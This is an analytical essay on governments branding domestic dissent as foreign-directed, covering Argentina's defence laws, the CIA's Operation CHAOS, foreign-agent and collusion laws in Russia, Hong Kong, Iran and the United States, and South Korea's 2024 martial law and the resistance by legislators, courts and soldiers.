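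Pion-Berlin and Lopez consider the guerrillas beaten by the end of 1975 and capable only of "sporadic and futile acts" by early 1976. They understate what the guerrillas could still do, since a Montonero bomb killed more than 20 people in a police dining room in July 1976. But the army did not expect a long war. A directive in the archive of the Comisión por la Memoria set out a plan to turn subversion into a police problem by the end of 1976 and to "annihilate" what remained of the guerrilla organizations from 1977. If the government expected to face only a police problem, it had less need for soldiers and no reason to move from fighting to annihilation.

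Argentines still disagree about how to describe the period. Jacobin (2020) recounts the dispute over *Nunca Más*, the 1984 truth commission's report, whose prologue referred to terror from both the extreme right and the far left. Critics thought this treated guerrillas and the state as two equal demons. The government rewrote the prologue in 2006, and the original returned in 2016. Izaguirre, who writes from the left, accepts that Argentina was at war from 1973 but calls it a civil or class war.

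Calling it a war excuses the junta less than either side of this argument tends to assume. A serious guerrilla threat could justify sending soldiers to Tucumán but not murdering captives in Buenos Aires, because the laws of war also forbid killing prisoners. The disappeared died as prisoners, and nearly 70 per cent of them had been at home or at work when state agents took them, according to commission figures cited by Pion-Berlin and Lopez.

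### Argentina's line between defence and policing

After democracy returned in 1983, Argentina's legislators tried to stop the army from treating citizens as its enemy again. A 1988 law defined national defence as a response to "aggressions of external origin" and left internal security to a separate law, which followed in 1992. That law lets the president use combat troops inside the country only in exceptional cases, after declaring a state of siege. Both laws had support from rival parties.

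An important part of the barrier rested on a presidential decree, a weaker legal basis than a law. According to elDiarioAR's *La Ley de Soberanía da más poder a las FFAA*, the 1988 law did not say that an external attack had to come from another state. A 2006 decree added that requirement and also barred the armed forces from planning or training for internal security. President Mauricio Macri loosened the rule by decree in 2018, and his successor, Alberto Fernández, restored it in 2020. In December 2024, a decree by President Javier Milei's government extended defence to cover terrorist and other transnational organizations.

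Milei's government sent Congress a bill in September 2026 that would write this broader definition into law, redefining defence to cover threats "of a state or non-state character". The armed forces could then protect critical infrastructure, including health services, energy and the financial system, and a new security council under the president would decide what counted as critical. The bill would also create crimes of foreign influence and punish companies that, without Argentine permission, exploit resources in the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims as the Malvinas. The public debate began with the Falklands provision.

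Argentina's government argues that the existing rules no longer deal with modern threats. The country has some reason to worry about attackers who do not belong to a foreign army. In 1994 a bomb at a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires killed 85 people. But police and courts are mainly responsible for preventing and investigating such attacks, and soldiers guarding a power station would not have prevented the 1994 bombing.

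The bill stops well short of the 1975 decrees. It leaves the internal security law in force and does not explicitly allow soldiers to patrol streets or put down protests, as elDiarioAR points out. Its effect would depend on how broadly officials interpreted the term "non-state threat" and how many domestic sites they called critical. It would also be much harder for a future president to reverse than a decree, because repealing it would take another act of Congress.

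Congress had narrowed parts of the bill before the lower house's planned vote on 18 November 2026. According to El Cronista's *Ley Malvinas*, a committee report limited the new council's role in internal security. Novedades del Sur's *Oficialismo busca aprobar ley de Malvinas con capítulo en duda* (2026) describes an added congressional commission, to which the government would have to report the council's decisions within 48 hours. On the day of the planned vote, a further draft renamed the body the Council of Strategic Affairs and removed the security minister's permanent seat. An official told La Nación that the new name made clear the council dealt with defence rather than security.

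Some officers are also wary, mainly about money. De Vedia (2026) reports in *Escepticismo en las Fuerzas Armadas por el proyecto de Milei* that many share the government's general view but think the bill does not address low pay and an inadequate budget. According to Aries Online's *Malvinas*, one general warned that an army preparing for unconventional threats should not take over the work of the security forces.

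## Treating domestic dissent as foreign-directed

Argentina's junta treated its victims as part of a foreign enemy without having to prove that any foreigner had given them orders. Governments that work through statutes and courts usually have to assert a link between a citizen and a foreign power, such as a bank transfer, a meeting or a shared belief, because citizens have protections that enemy agents lack. Ministers or prosecutors then classify the case under a legal category such as foreign agent, collusion, treason or terrorism. This lets the government use secret surveillance, frozen bank accounts, special courts and other powers that would be hard to justify against an ordinary protester.

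### Four kinds of foreign link

Suppose farmers are protesting against a dam that a neighbouring state downstream also opposes. The farmers could be connected to that state in several ways.

- *Direction.* The neighbour's embassy tells the organizers which road to block, and they block it.
- *Funding.* A foundation in the neighbouring state pays the group's rent, but the farmers decide what to do.
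- *Influence.* A farmer joins after watching the neighbour's television reports about the dam.
- *Agreement.* The farmers and the neighbour oppose the dam for their own reasons and have never been in contact.

A neighbouring state may direct a farmers' protest, fund it, influence it, or simply agree with it. Only direction makes the protest the neighbouring state's own action. Funding deserves some scrutiny, since a donor can attach conditions until it is in effect giving orders, and voters may reasonably want to know who is paying. Influence and agreement are unavoidable in any country that gets foreign news. An official who wants to discredit the farmers can truthfully call them "linked to a foreign power" in all four cases.

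### Operation CHAOS

In the summer of 1967, riots broke out in American cities while the movement against the Vietnam War was growing. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the unrest. On 15 August a senior CIA official ordered the agency's counterintelligence staff to set up an operation to find out. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, later testified that he had acted under continuing pressure from the president. *Special Operations Group*, a chapter in the 1975 report of the Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford appointed, cites an FBI memorandum from the time that supports his testimony.

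According to a declassified CIA record, the agency aimed to establish "the nature and extent of illegal and subversive connections" that might exist between American activists and communist or other hostile elements abroad. The law creating the CIA barred it from internal security work. But judging whether an American's foreign contacts mattered required knowing who the American was and what he was doing at home, so the task was bound to bring the agency close to that limit.

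The CIA reported its findings repeatedly over the next few years:

- In November 1967 it found little evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement, and none of significant foreign money.
- In September 1968, in a paper called "Restless Youth", it traced student radicalism to social and political alienation at home rather than a conspiracy abroad.
- In June 1969 it found that communists encouraged the protests through propaganda and international conferences. There was very little evidence of communist funding or training and none of direction or control.
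- In June 1970, and again in January 1971, it found no evidence that foreign governments controlled the movements or were then capable of directing them.

The analysts had distinguished between foreign influence, funding and direction, and had found only influence to any real extent. Meanwhile, the operation kept growing. It received the code name CHAOS in July 1968 and eventually had a staff of 52. Over six years it compiled about 13,000 files, including 7,200 on American citizens, and a computer index of more than 300,000 people and organizations, almost all of them American and with no apparent connection to espionage.

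CHAOS got most of its early information from the FBI and from CIA stations abroad. It also gave a watch list of Americans to CIA staff who were intercepting mail to and from the Soviet Union. From October 1969 it recruited fewer than 30 agents of its own and used three of them to report on dissent inside the United States. It sent one to Washington in 1971 to get close to the leaders of the "May Day" protests. The commission found that this went beyond the CIA's authority.

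Analysts indexed every name in the reports they received and had little time to judge whether each one mattered. They opened a file on the publisher Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. They also clipped reviews of a sexually explicit film because Grove Press distributed it.

### Why finding nothing did not end the search

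The White House took each negative report as a sign that the CIA had not looked hard enough. On 20 June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an aide to President Richard Nixon, wrote that earlier reports suggested the agency could not collect enough information on the protest movement. He asked what gaps existed and how to get "maximum possible coverage", and gave the CIA ten days to reply. The agency's answer was again negative, and within months its CHAOS program was running agents.

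Huston's question had some merit. An intelligence agency that has barely looked cannot rule anything out, and the CIA told the White House that recent restrictions had kept it from reaching people who might know about communist efforts. But nothing in the commission's account suggests that either president decided how much searching would be enough. Without such a limit, the lack of evidence could always justify more collection. The CIA also wanted to show that its conclusion was right, so it kept adding resources to confirm it.

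The people best placed to object often could not see what CHAOS was doing. It worked from a vaulted basement and used its own restricted message channel. In November 1972 it kept its files from the CIA's inspectors, and the commission found no sign that anyone had asked the agency's chief lawyer whether the operation was proper. Staff said the secrecy was partly meant to protect the privacy of the Americans in the files, but it also protected the agency. When Helms sent "Restless Youth" to Henry Kissinger in February 1969, he noted that its section on American students was outside the CIA's charter and would prove "most embarrassing" if anyone learned of it.

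One CIA division wanted "nothing to do" with CHAOS, and a group of middle managers questioned the operation in two memoranda in 1971. According to a note of December 1972, Helms held that the agency could not stop a legitimate operation simply because some of its members disliked it.

The CIA wound down CHAOS because the protests were subsiding. As American involvement in Vietnam ended, officials worried less about foreign influence, and the agency closed the operation on 15 March 1974. The Rockefeller Commission accepted that investigating foreign influence from abroad had been a proper mission, and that doing it fairly had probably required some information on domestic dissent. But it concluded that the CIA had collected far more than it needed and that some of its domestic activities were unlawful.

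The FBI received more than 3,000 memoranda from CHAOS. From 1956 to 1971 it also ran a set of programmes known as COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, using methods such as anonymous letters that set allies against each other. The first target was the American Communist Party, which did take Soviet money. The FBI later extended the methods to civil rights groups, the antiwar left and the Ku Klux Klan. It justified watching Martin Luther King partly by citing his adviser Stanley Levison, who had once helped with the Communist Party's finances, but it never showed that the party directed King.

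The Senate's Church Committee reported in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) that the FBI had conducted 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" between 1955 and 1975. The bureau's intelligence targets included opponents of the Vietnam War, the women's liberation movement and a conservative Christian council.

### Laws that make the link easier to prove

CHAOS operated in secret and had to look for foreign control of domestic dissent. A government can avoid having to find such control by writing a law that requires only a weaker foreign link.

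| | Link the government asserts | Legal category | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | Foreign money or, since 2022, foreign "influence" | Foreign agent | Compulsory labels, bans on some work, restricted income, possible prison |
| **Hong Kong** | Asking a foreign state for sanctions or other hostile acts, or conspiring with it | Collusion | Frozen assets, trial without a jury, up to life in prison |
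| **Iran** | Acting for the United States or Israel | Espionage or "waging war against God" | Revolutionary courts, death penalty |
| **United States** | Supporting a foreign group the government has listed | Material support for terrorism | Frozen assets, up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies |

Russia passed its foreign agent law in July 2012, after large protests over a disputed parliamentary election. Vladimir Putin had accused the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, of giving the protesters a signal. The law required organizations to register as foreign agents if they received money from abroad and engaged in "political activity", which the authorities interpreted very broadly. Officials said it would let Russians see who was paying for politics, and compared it to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. But the American act generally applies only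 to those who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control, while the Russian authorities did not have to show that the money came with any instructions.

In 2015 Russia's justice ministry labeled the Dynasty Foundation, which supported Russian science, a "foreign agent." Its founder, the Russian businessman Dmitry Zimin, had funded it with his own money, held in accounts abroad. He closed it that year.

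Legislators later extended the law to media outlets and individuals. Since December 2022, being under foreign "influence" has been enough for the label, even without foreign money, and influence can mean persuasion. People with the label must put it on what they publish, and cannot hold public office or teach children in state schools. Since March 2025, much of their income in Russia, such as royalties and rent, has had to go into special accounts that they cannot use until they lose the label. A change in October 2025 let prosecutors bring criminal charges after one earlier penalty for breaking the rules instead of two.

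The European Court of Human Rights rejected the transparency argument in 2022, when it found that the original law violated the freedom of association of the 73 Russian organizations that brought the case. In 2024 it ruled against the expanded version as well, partly because the label misleads the public about people who are not under foreign control. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, which oversees the court, and it ignored the ruling.

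### Jimmy Lai and the crime of asking

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, after a year of protests that it blamed partly on foreign forces. The law's article on collusion makes it a crime to ask a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. Prosecutors do not have to show that a foreign government told the accused to do anything.

Jimmy Lai owned *Apple Daily*, a popular newspaper that supported the protests. Police arrested him in August 2020. In 2021 the government froze his shares and the newspaper's accounts, and *Apple Daily* closed that June because it could not pay its staff. No court heard the evidence against him until his trial began in December 2023, more than two years after the newspaper closed.

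In December 2025, three Hong Kong judges, from a list approved by the city's leader, convicted Jimmy Lai of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material. The prosecution showed that he had met US Vice President Mike Pence in 2019 and had supported activists who campaigned for sanctions. Lai said he stopped calling for sanctions once the national security law made it a crime, but the judges found that he had continued less openly. They sentenced him to 20 years in prison in February 2026.

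The government maintains that the case has nothing to do with press freedom and that any state would punish someone who invited foreign powers to harm it. Washington did impose sanctions on Hong Kong officials in August 2020, so the danger was real. Lai's supporters answer that he was lobbying and publishing opinions, which a free society allows. They have a good argument that the offence is too broad, since it treats sanctions on a handful of officials as an attack on the whole country. The United States has a somewhat similar law, the Logan Act of 1799, which bars citizens from unauthorized dealings with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, but nobody has ever been convicted under it.

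### Iran's account of the 2026 protests

Protests began in Tehran's markets on 28 December 2025, after Iran's currency fell to a record low, and spread across the country. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at first said officials should talk to protesters but put "rioters" in their place. As the crowds grew and called for an end to the regime, the authorities cut off the internet and security forces killed very large numbers of people. On 17 January Khamenei acknowledged several thousand deaths and blamed the United States and Israel. The attorney general had already warned that participants could be charged with waging war against God, which carries the death penalty.

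The Iranian government put the death toll at 3,117 and said terrorists had killed many of them. HRANA, a US-based monitoring group, had confirmed more than 6,000 deaths by the end of January. Human rights organizations said security forces had fired on largely unarmed crowds.

Iran had good reason to worry about foreign agents. When Israel attacked in June 2025, it used operatives and drones already inside the country. During the protests, a Persian-language account associated with Israel's intelligence service urged Iranians into the streets and claimed to be there with them. President Trump told Iranians to keep protesting and that help was on its way. These statements are clear evidence of foreign encouragement, but weaker evidence of any further involvement, since an intelligence service gains by exaggerating its reach. Shopkeepers whose savings had collapsed had their own reason to protest.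 The presence of some agents in a crowd would not justify shooting the unarmed people around them.

### NSPM-7 and the foreign terrorist list

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025) cites Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life and attacks on immigration officers, concluding that the violence "does not emerge organically" and attributing it to organized campaigns. Trump started from the premise that someone was organizing dissent, whereas Johnson and Nixon had asked the CIA to find out if this was the case.

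The violence he cited was real, but he chose his examples selectively and did not mention the June 2025 murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota. He also said that the violence had common threads, including "anti-capitalism" and hostility towards traditional views on family and religion. Millions of peaceful people hold such beliefs, so holding them is poor evidence that someone is planning an attack.

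NSPM-7 is mainly about domestic groups, and foreign links appear in one clause. That clause directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate organizations and certain Americans that break the foreign agents law or launder money by supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. The Americans it covers live abroad or have "close ties" to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. Read narrowly, the clause covers only crimes. But investigators have to start before they know whether anyone has committed one, and an ordinary foreign donor could be enough to attract their attention. Baker McKenzie's *North America federal strategy targets domestic terrorism* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that organizations with foreign donors or international partners will face scrutiny.

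The memorandum also directs the Treasury to trace the money behind political violence and the tax service to make sure that no tax-exempt group finances it. DLA Piper's *NSPM-7* (2025) notes that Scott Bessent was both Treasury secretary and acting head of the tax service. Under separate heads, one agency might have hesitated to act against a suspected organization even if the other did not.

The ACLU replied that the president "cannot rewrite the Constitution by memo or otherwise", in a passage quoted in the Sisters of Mercy's *Everyday Justice* (2025), and that the First Amendment still protects protest and donations. NSPM-7 itself requires agencies to act within existing law, which matters most for designations. Three days before the memorandum, Trump issued an order that Morrison Foerster's *Presidential Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025) describes as "purporting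 to designate" Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organization. The law firm wrote "purporting" because Congress has not created a list of domestic terrorist organizations. NSPM-7 lets the attorney general recommend more groups for designation, but designating a group does not make it a crime to support it.

The State Department keeps such a list for foreign groups, and in November 2025 it added four from Europe: Antifa Ost in Germany, an anarchist federation in Italy and two organizations in Greece. It said they had carried out or threatened bombings and beatings. Members of Antifa Ost had attacked people with hammers, though German officials said the danger from the group had fallen because many of its violent members were in custody. Americans who knowingly send money to any of the four groups, or work under their direction, now risk up to 20 years in prison.

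Unlike the domestic designation, a foreign one can therefore give investigators a reason to look for support for the listed groups among people who call themselves anti-fascist and share some of the groups' beliefs, much as CHAOS looked for links to Moscow among opponents of the war. It does not make an American protester a terrorist for calling himself anti-fascist, since prosecutors would still have to prove that he supported one of the listed groups.

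### Whether the label turns people against protesters

Hong Kong offers a rough test of whether the public believes such claims. Officials there and in Beijing blamed foreign forces for the protests for much of 2019. In the district elections that November, candidates who supported the protesters' cause won about 57 per cent of the vote and more than 380 of the 452 seats, on a record turnout of about 71 per cent. Their side had won roughly the same share in earlier legislative elections. The accusation evidently did not drive away most of their supporters, although it may have kept others from joining them.

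An election cannot isolate the effect of the label, because voters were also reacting to police violence, vandalism by protesters and the government's refusal to compromise. An experiment could better isolate it by giving everyone the same description of a protest and telling a randomly chosen half that a foreign government had paid for it. Researchers would then ask whether people sympathized with the protesters and whether the police should arrest them. Comparing versions that claim foreign direction, funding or mere agreement would show whether people notice the difference. In Russia or Iran, however, many would be afraid to express sympathy for a supposed foreign agent, so the experiment could overstate how much the label had changed their minds.

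The label can also work without persuading anyone. Only a small part of the government knew whom CHAOS had files on. A Russian employer may think the foreign agents law is absurd and still avoid hiring someone on the list. A government has less reason to care whether the public believes the label if it only needs banks, employers and police to act on it.

### What would prove direction

Some claims of foreign interference are true. Morris Childs, a senior American communist who secretly worked for the FBI, made dozens of trips to Moscow and other communist capitals beginning in 1958. Over two decades, he and his brother handled about $28 million in Soviet money for the American Communist Party. The FBI knew who sent the money and who received it. No comparable evidence connected the antiwar movement to Moscow.

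Interference can also involve people who know nothing about it. In May 2016 two groups held opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, one against the "Islamization" of Texas and the other in support of Muslims. A Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, had set up both events through Facebook pages that posed as American. It directed the rallies in that it chose the time and place, but the people who came were expressing their own opinions. The appropriate response was to expose and charge the Russians, as American prosecutors did in 2018, and to leave the protesters alone.

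International law sets a high standard for finding that a state directed an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make it responsible for everything they did. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the particular operations. Although the case concerned a state's responsibility rather than a citizen's punishment, a government that calls a protest foreign-directed makes much the same claim on far less evidence.

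Direct evidence of foreign direction would be instructions from a foreign official that reached the organizers, followed by actions that matched them. The case is stronger if the organizers did something they had previously opposed, or if the foreign power cut off their money when they refused. Investigators would also need to show that the organizers knew who was giving the orders. Payments, meetings and matching slogans can be good reasons to look for such evidence, but all are compatible with people making their own decisions. Proof that an organizer followed foreign orders does not show that the thousands of people who came to the march did.

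## How legislatures, courts and soldiers have stopped such moves

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, described his domestic opponents as allies of North Korea and sent soldiers to parliament. He gave no proof that North Korea directed his opponents. The legislature voted against martial law while soldiers were inside the building, and by then several officers had delayed or refused orders from their superiors. Martial law lasted about six hours.

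### The declaration and the vote

Yoon's party held a minority of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. In a televised address that began at about 10:24 p.m., he said he was acting against "North Korea's communist forces" and "shameless pro-North, anti-state factions" (The Korea Times, 2024). He described no attack by North Korea, though it is a real enemy with nuclear weapons. According to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026), his main complaints were that the opposition had impeached senior officials and cut his budget.

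South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. The army's decree, translated in The Standard's *Full text of South Koreas martial law decree* (2024), banned all political activities, "including the activities of the National Assembly". It therefore banned meetings of the only body that could legally force the president to lift martial law.

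Yoon had already evaded one check, the legal requirement to hold a Cabinet meeting before the declaration. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that he first told six ministers of his plan, then summoned six more to make up a quorum and started the meeting when four of them had arrived. He never notified the other seven ministers.

| Approximate time | Event |
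|---|---|
| 10:24 p.m. | Yoon begins his address |
| 10:49 p.m. | Special forces first ask to fly helicopters to the Assembly |
| 11:00 p.m. | The decree takes effect |
| 11:31 p.m. | The army approves the flights |
| 11:48 p.m. | The first helicopters land |
| 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1:00 a.m. | The Assembly votes by 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
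| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon lifts it |

Police had closed the gates, so some members, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors. Of the 190 members who voted, 18 belonged to Yoon's party.

### What the soldiers did

The helicopters needed permission to cross a no-fly zone. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the command that guards the capital, asked what the flights were for and withheld permission when he got no proper answer. His superiors approved the flights about 40 minutes after the first request. Soldiers entered the main building only about half an hour before the vote, so without that delay they might have arrived while the chamber was still nearly empty.

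Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that his commander had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building. Cho told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon himself had told him by telephone to break down the doors and bring the lawmakers out, and that he did not obey. Military lawyers objected to a separate order to seize computer servers at the election commission, and some officers sent there stopped on the way.

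These delays mattered because the Assembly could not vote until 151 members had reached the chamber, and Woo insisted on following the normal procedure so that nobody could later challenge the result. Until the vote, officers had a president's order and no competing instruction from another branch of government. The vote gave them a clear legal reason to stop, and the troops began to withdraw soon afterwards. If the troops had emptied the chamber at midnight, officers with doubts would have had to rely on their own reading of the constitution.

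How much of the restraint came from the troops rather than from Yoon is disputed. Yoon denies ordering violence. The court that convicted him of insurrection found that he had tried to keep physical force to a minimum, but also that he had sent the troops to paralyse the Assembly. He may have wanted the chamber emptied with few injuries.

The vote did not end martial law by itself, either. The Asia Business Daily's *[Full Text] President Yoon's Emergency Martial Law Lift Declaration Urgent Statement* reports that Yoon announced he was lifting martial law about three and a half hours after the resolution. A junior officer testified that he had overheard Yoon tell a commander on the telephone to carry on, because Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times.

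### The drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. Prosecutors say that Yoon, defence minister Kim Yong-hyun and military counterintelligence chief Yeo In-hyung ordered the flights to provoke an attack that would justify martial law. Tensions rose, but North Korea did not attack, and Yoon declared martial law anyway.

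A Seoul court accepted the prosecutors' account in June 2026 and sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years in prison. Yoon's lawyers had argued that nobody briefed him on the mission. *Yoon convicted in North Korea drone case* (여, 2026) reports that the judges replied that it could not have gone ahead without his approval. They also found that Yeo had discussed the timing and conditions for martial law with Kim and had taken steps to hide the operation. The talks about martial law are better evidence of the drones' purpose than the secrecy, which proves little because armies normally conceal such missions.

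On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut both sentences to 23 years. It still held that the operation was meant to create a pretext, and condemned the plan to provoke North Korea as highly reprehensible, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). 박 (2026) reports in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* that the judges, unlike the first court, did not consider a risk of armed conflict to be actual harm to South Korea's military interests. They also thought prosecutors had not sufficiently proved that the defendants meant to leak secrets such as the drones' flight paths.

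Yoon says he neither ordered nor approved the flights, and that they were a legitimate response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons North Korea had sent across the border. North Korea did send the balloons, and a government could have sent drones in response, but two courts have now found that this government had another purpose. On the day of the appeal ruling, it was not known whether either side would take the case to the Supreme Court.

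### Removing and prosecuting the president

Yoon's party blocked a first attempt to impeach him on 7 December 2024 by boycotting the vote. A week later the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than needed, and this suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. It held that there had been no war or comparable emergency, and that he could have answered impeachments and budget cuts by ordinary political means. It also found that he had ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out. The judges gave Yoon no credit for the quick end of martial law, which they attributed to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

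한 (2026), in *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*, counts nine criminal cases against Yoon. Four had produced these results by early December 2026.

| Charge | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Benefiting the enemy and abuse of power (the drones) | 23 years, December 2026 | Could still go to the Supreme Court |
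| Obstructing his arrest, bypassing the Cabinet and related charges | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |
| Perjury | Acquitted | Final since November 2026 |

The insurrection conviction depends on what Yoon did to the Assembly. *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*, by Koo, quotes the chief judge, who held that using martial law to "impede or paralyze for a certain period" a constitutional body amounts to subverting the constitution. Yoon answers that blocking a building for part of one night cannot count as disabling the Assembly for any considerable time. Under his argument, a president could avoid an insurrection conviction because others stopped him quickly, though the law must distinguish an insurrection from a brief abuse of power.

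Prosecutors want a death sentence. They also complain that the trial court defined the preparation period too narrowly, as SBS's *특검, '내란 우두머리' 윤석열 2심에서도 사형 구형* reports. If the appeals judges agree, they could treat the drone flights as part of the preparation.

Courts have found it harder to judge officials who failed to stop Yoon. A trial court sentenced the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in prison, and an appeals court reduced this to 15 after rejecting the charge that he had a duty under criminal law to restrain the president at the Cabinet meeting. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back. It required strict proof that Han intended to subvert the constitution when he committed each act, and rejected his conviction for helping to make the Cabinet meeting look proper. The next day the Democratic Party, which now governs, called for the chief justice's impeachment.

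### Steel mills and internment

The Korean courts ruled after martial law had ended. American judges have sometimes had to rule on a president's claims during a war, and the Supreme Court reached opposite results in two such cases.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before steelworkers could strike, arguing that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front. Fifty-five days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson was alarmed by the idea that a president could "vastly enlarge his mastery over the internal affairs of the country" by sending troops abroad on his own authority. Truman gave the mills back immediately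 after the ruling.

Fred Korematsu, an American-born welder, stayed in California in May 1942 when the army ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave his area. The government sent about 120,000 people to camps, most of them citizens. In December 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion order by six to three in *Korematsu v. United States*. It avoided ruling separately on detention, but in practice it accepted the policy that had filled the camps. On the same day, it ruled unanimously in Mitsuye Endo's case that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. By then people had spent more than two years in the camps, and the army had announced the day before that it was ending the general exclusion.

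An important difference between the cases was that Congress had refused to give presidents the power Truman claimed, but in March 1942 had made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders. The steel companies also had money, lawyers and newspapers on their side, whereas Japanese Americans were an unpopular minority in a war that had begun with an attack on American territory.

The justices in *Korematsu* also lacked facts that the government had. The army claimed that people on the coast had been signalling to Japanese submarines. Justice Department lawyers knew that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had contradicted this, but their brief did not plainly tell the Court. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because the government had withheld such evidence. Jackson, who dissented in 1944, doubted that judges could ever test a general's claim of necessity.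 He thought they should still refuse to approve the order, because approval would set a precedent that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use.

### Wartime rulings in ordinary cases

Two famous cases cannot show what judges usually do in wartime. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein et al., 2005) examined the Court's civil rights and liberties cases from the Second World War to the start of the war in Afghanistan. It compared wartime cases with peacetime cases that were otherwise similar, for instance in their subject and in the political make-up of the Court, because differences in the justices and the disputes before them would make a simple comparison of war years with peace years misleading.

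Researchers found that the justices were substantially less likely to side with the person claiming a right when the country was at war, but only in cases unrelated to the war. Someone who challenged a police search in a burglary case, for example, had a worse chance of winning in wartime. The researchers found no evidence of such an effect in disputes over matters like military orders.

The study suggests that in war-related cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress and the president have followed the proper process. This fits both *Youngstown* and *Korematsu* and would explain why war had no consistent effect on who won such cases, but it is a conjecture. Few of the cases concerned the war directly, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Governments also influence which war-related cases reach the Court. In the Alien Enemies Act litigation,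 for example, the appeal became moot after officials removed the challengers by other means.

The result for ordinary cases is better supported and in some ways more worrying. A wartime ruling about a burglary becomes a precedent that courts may apply for decades without noticing that a war influenced it.

### How each check can fail

| | Legislature | Court | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information needed** | That the government has acted, and whether the danger justifies it | Evidence about the danger, and a case brought by someone affected | What an order is for, and good reason to think it unlawful |
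| **Speed** | Hours, if members can meet | Hours for a temporary order, months or years for a final ruling | Minutes |
| **How leaders bypass it** | Block the building, arrest members or control the majority | Withhold evidence, act before a ruling or disobey it | Choose loyal units, mislead them or punish refusal |

The Assembly needed very little secret information. Members could see that South Korea was not at war, and Yoon had announced his decision on television. A legislature would find a false report of an approaching attack much harder to judge in two hours. Some legislatures might also not want to resist. The Assembly's majority already opposed Yoon, and about 90 members of his own party did not vote. Defiance can also fail after a successful vote. In Brazil in 1968, the president gave himself the power to close Congress a day after deputies voted against him.

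Courts can examine evidence more carefully than a legislature can in an emergency, but only if the government discloses it. They are also slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months after he declared martial law, so it could have done little to help lawmakers if they had been trapped in the National Assembly. But courts can make lasting decisions about who holds power and what the law allows. *Youngstown*, for example, has also restrained later presidents.

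Soldiers can act faster than legislatures or courts, but they often know less about what is happening. Colonel Kim had reason to be suspicious because someone wanted to fly armed men to the parliament and would not say why. A unit told that North Korean agents had seized the building might have hurried. A government that could use machines instead of soldiers would avoid this hesitation.

Refusal by soldiers is also dangerous, because an army that feels free to judge its orders might refuse a lawful one, or decide that the legislature is the enemy, as Brazil's and Argentina's did. In Seoul, the officers' restraint protected a vote by elected members, and the soldiers left after it. That makes their refusal easier to defend than if they had gone on to choose the next government.

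### The same check in 1980

South Korea's legislature also had the power to demand an end to martial law in 1980. General Chun Doo-hwan, who had taken control of the army the previous December, extended martial law to the whole country on 17 May. The Assembly was due to meet three days later to discuss lifting it, but soldiers blocked the building and the members never voted. Troops killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju that month, and Chun later made himself president.

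Chun's soldiers controlled the Assembly building days before members were due to meet, whereas Yoon warned the Assembly immediately by appearing on live television. His troops arrived late, and the trial court concluded that he had not planned the operation very carefully. Mobile phones kept working, so members could call supporters and broadcast from outside the gates. Many Koreans also remembered Gwangju, which may have made soldiers more reluctant to hurt anyone and brought out crowds to block them. None of these advantages came from the rule that lets the Assembly end martial law, and a more careful president could remove several of them.

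In July 2025 South Korea's National Assembly changed the martial law statute to forbid soldiers and police from obstructing members trying to enter its building. The change gives officers a clearer reason to refuse orders to block members, but it does little for members whom the government arrests at home before declaring martial law.

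## Telling a necessary power from a pretext

Citizens can rarely check a claim about a foreign threat as easily as South Korea's legislators checked Yoon's. The evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and a government that publishes it could lose the source. But officials with no evidence can give the same reason for secrecy. Officials who want a new power gain by announcing a threat whether or not one exists.

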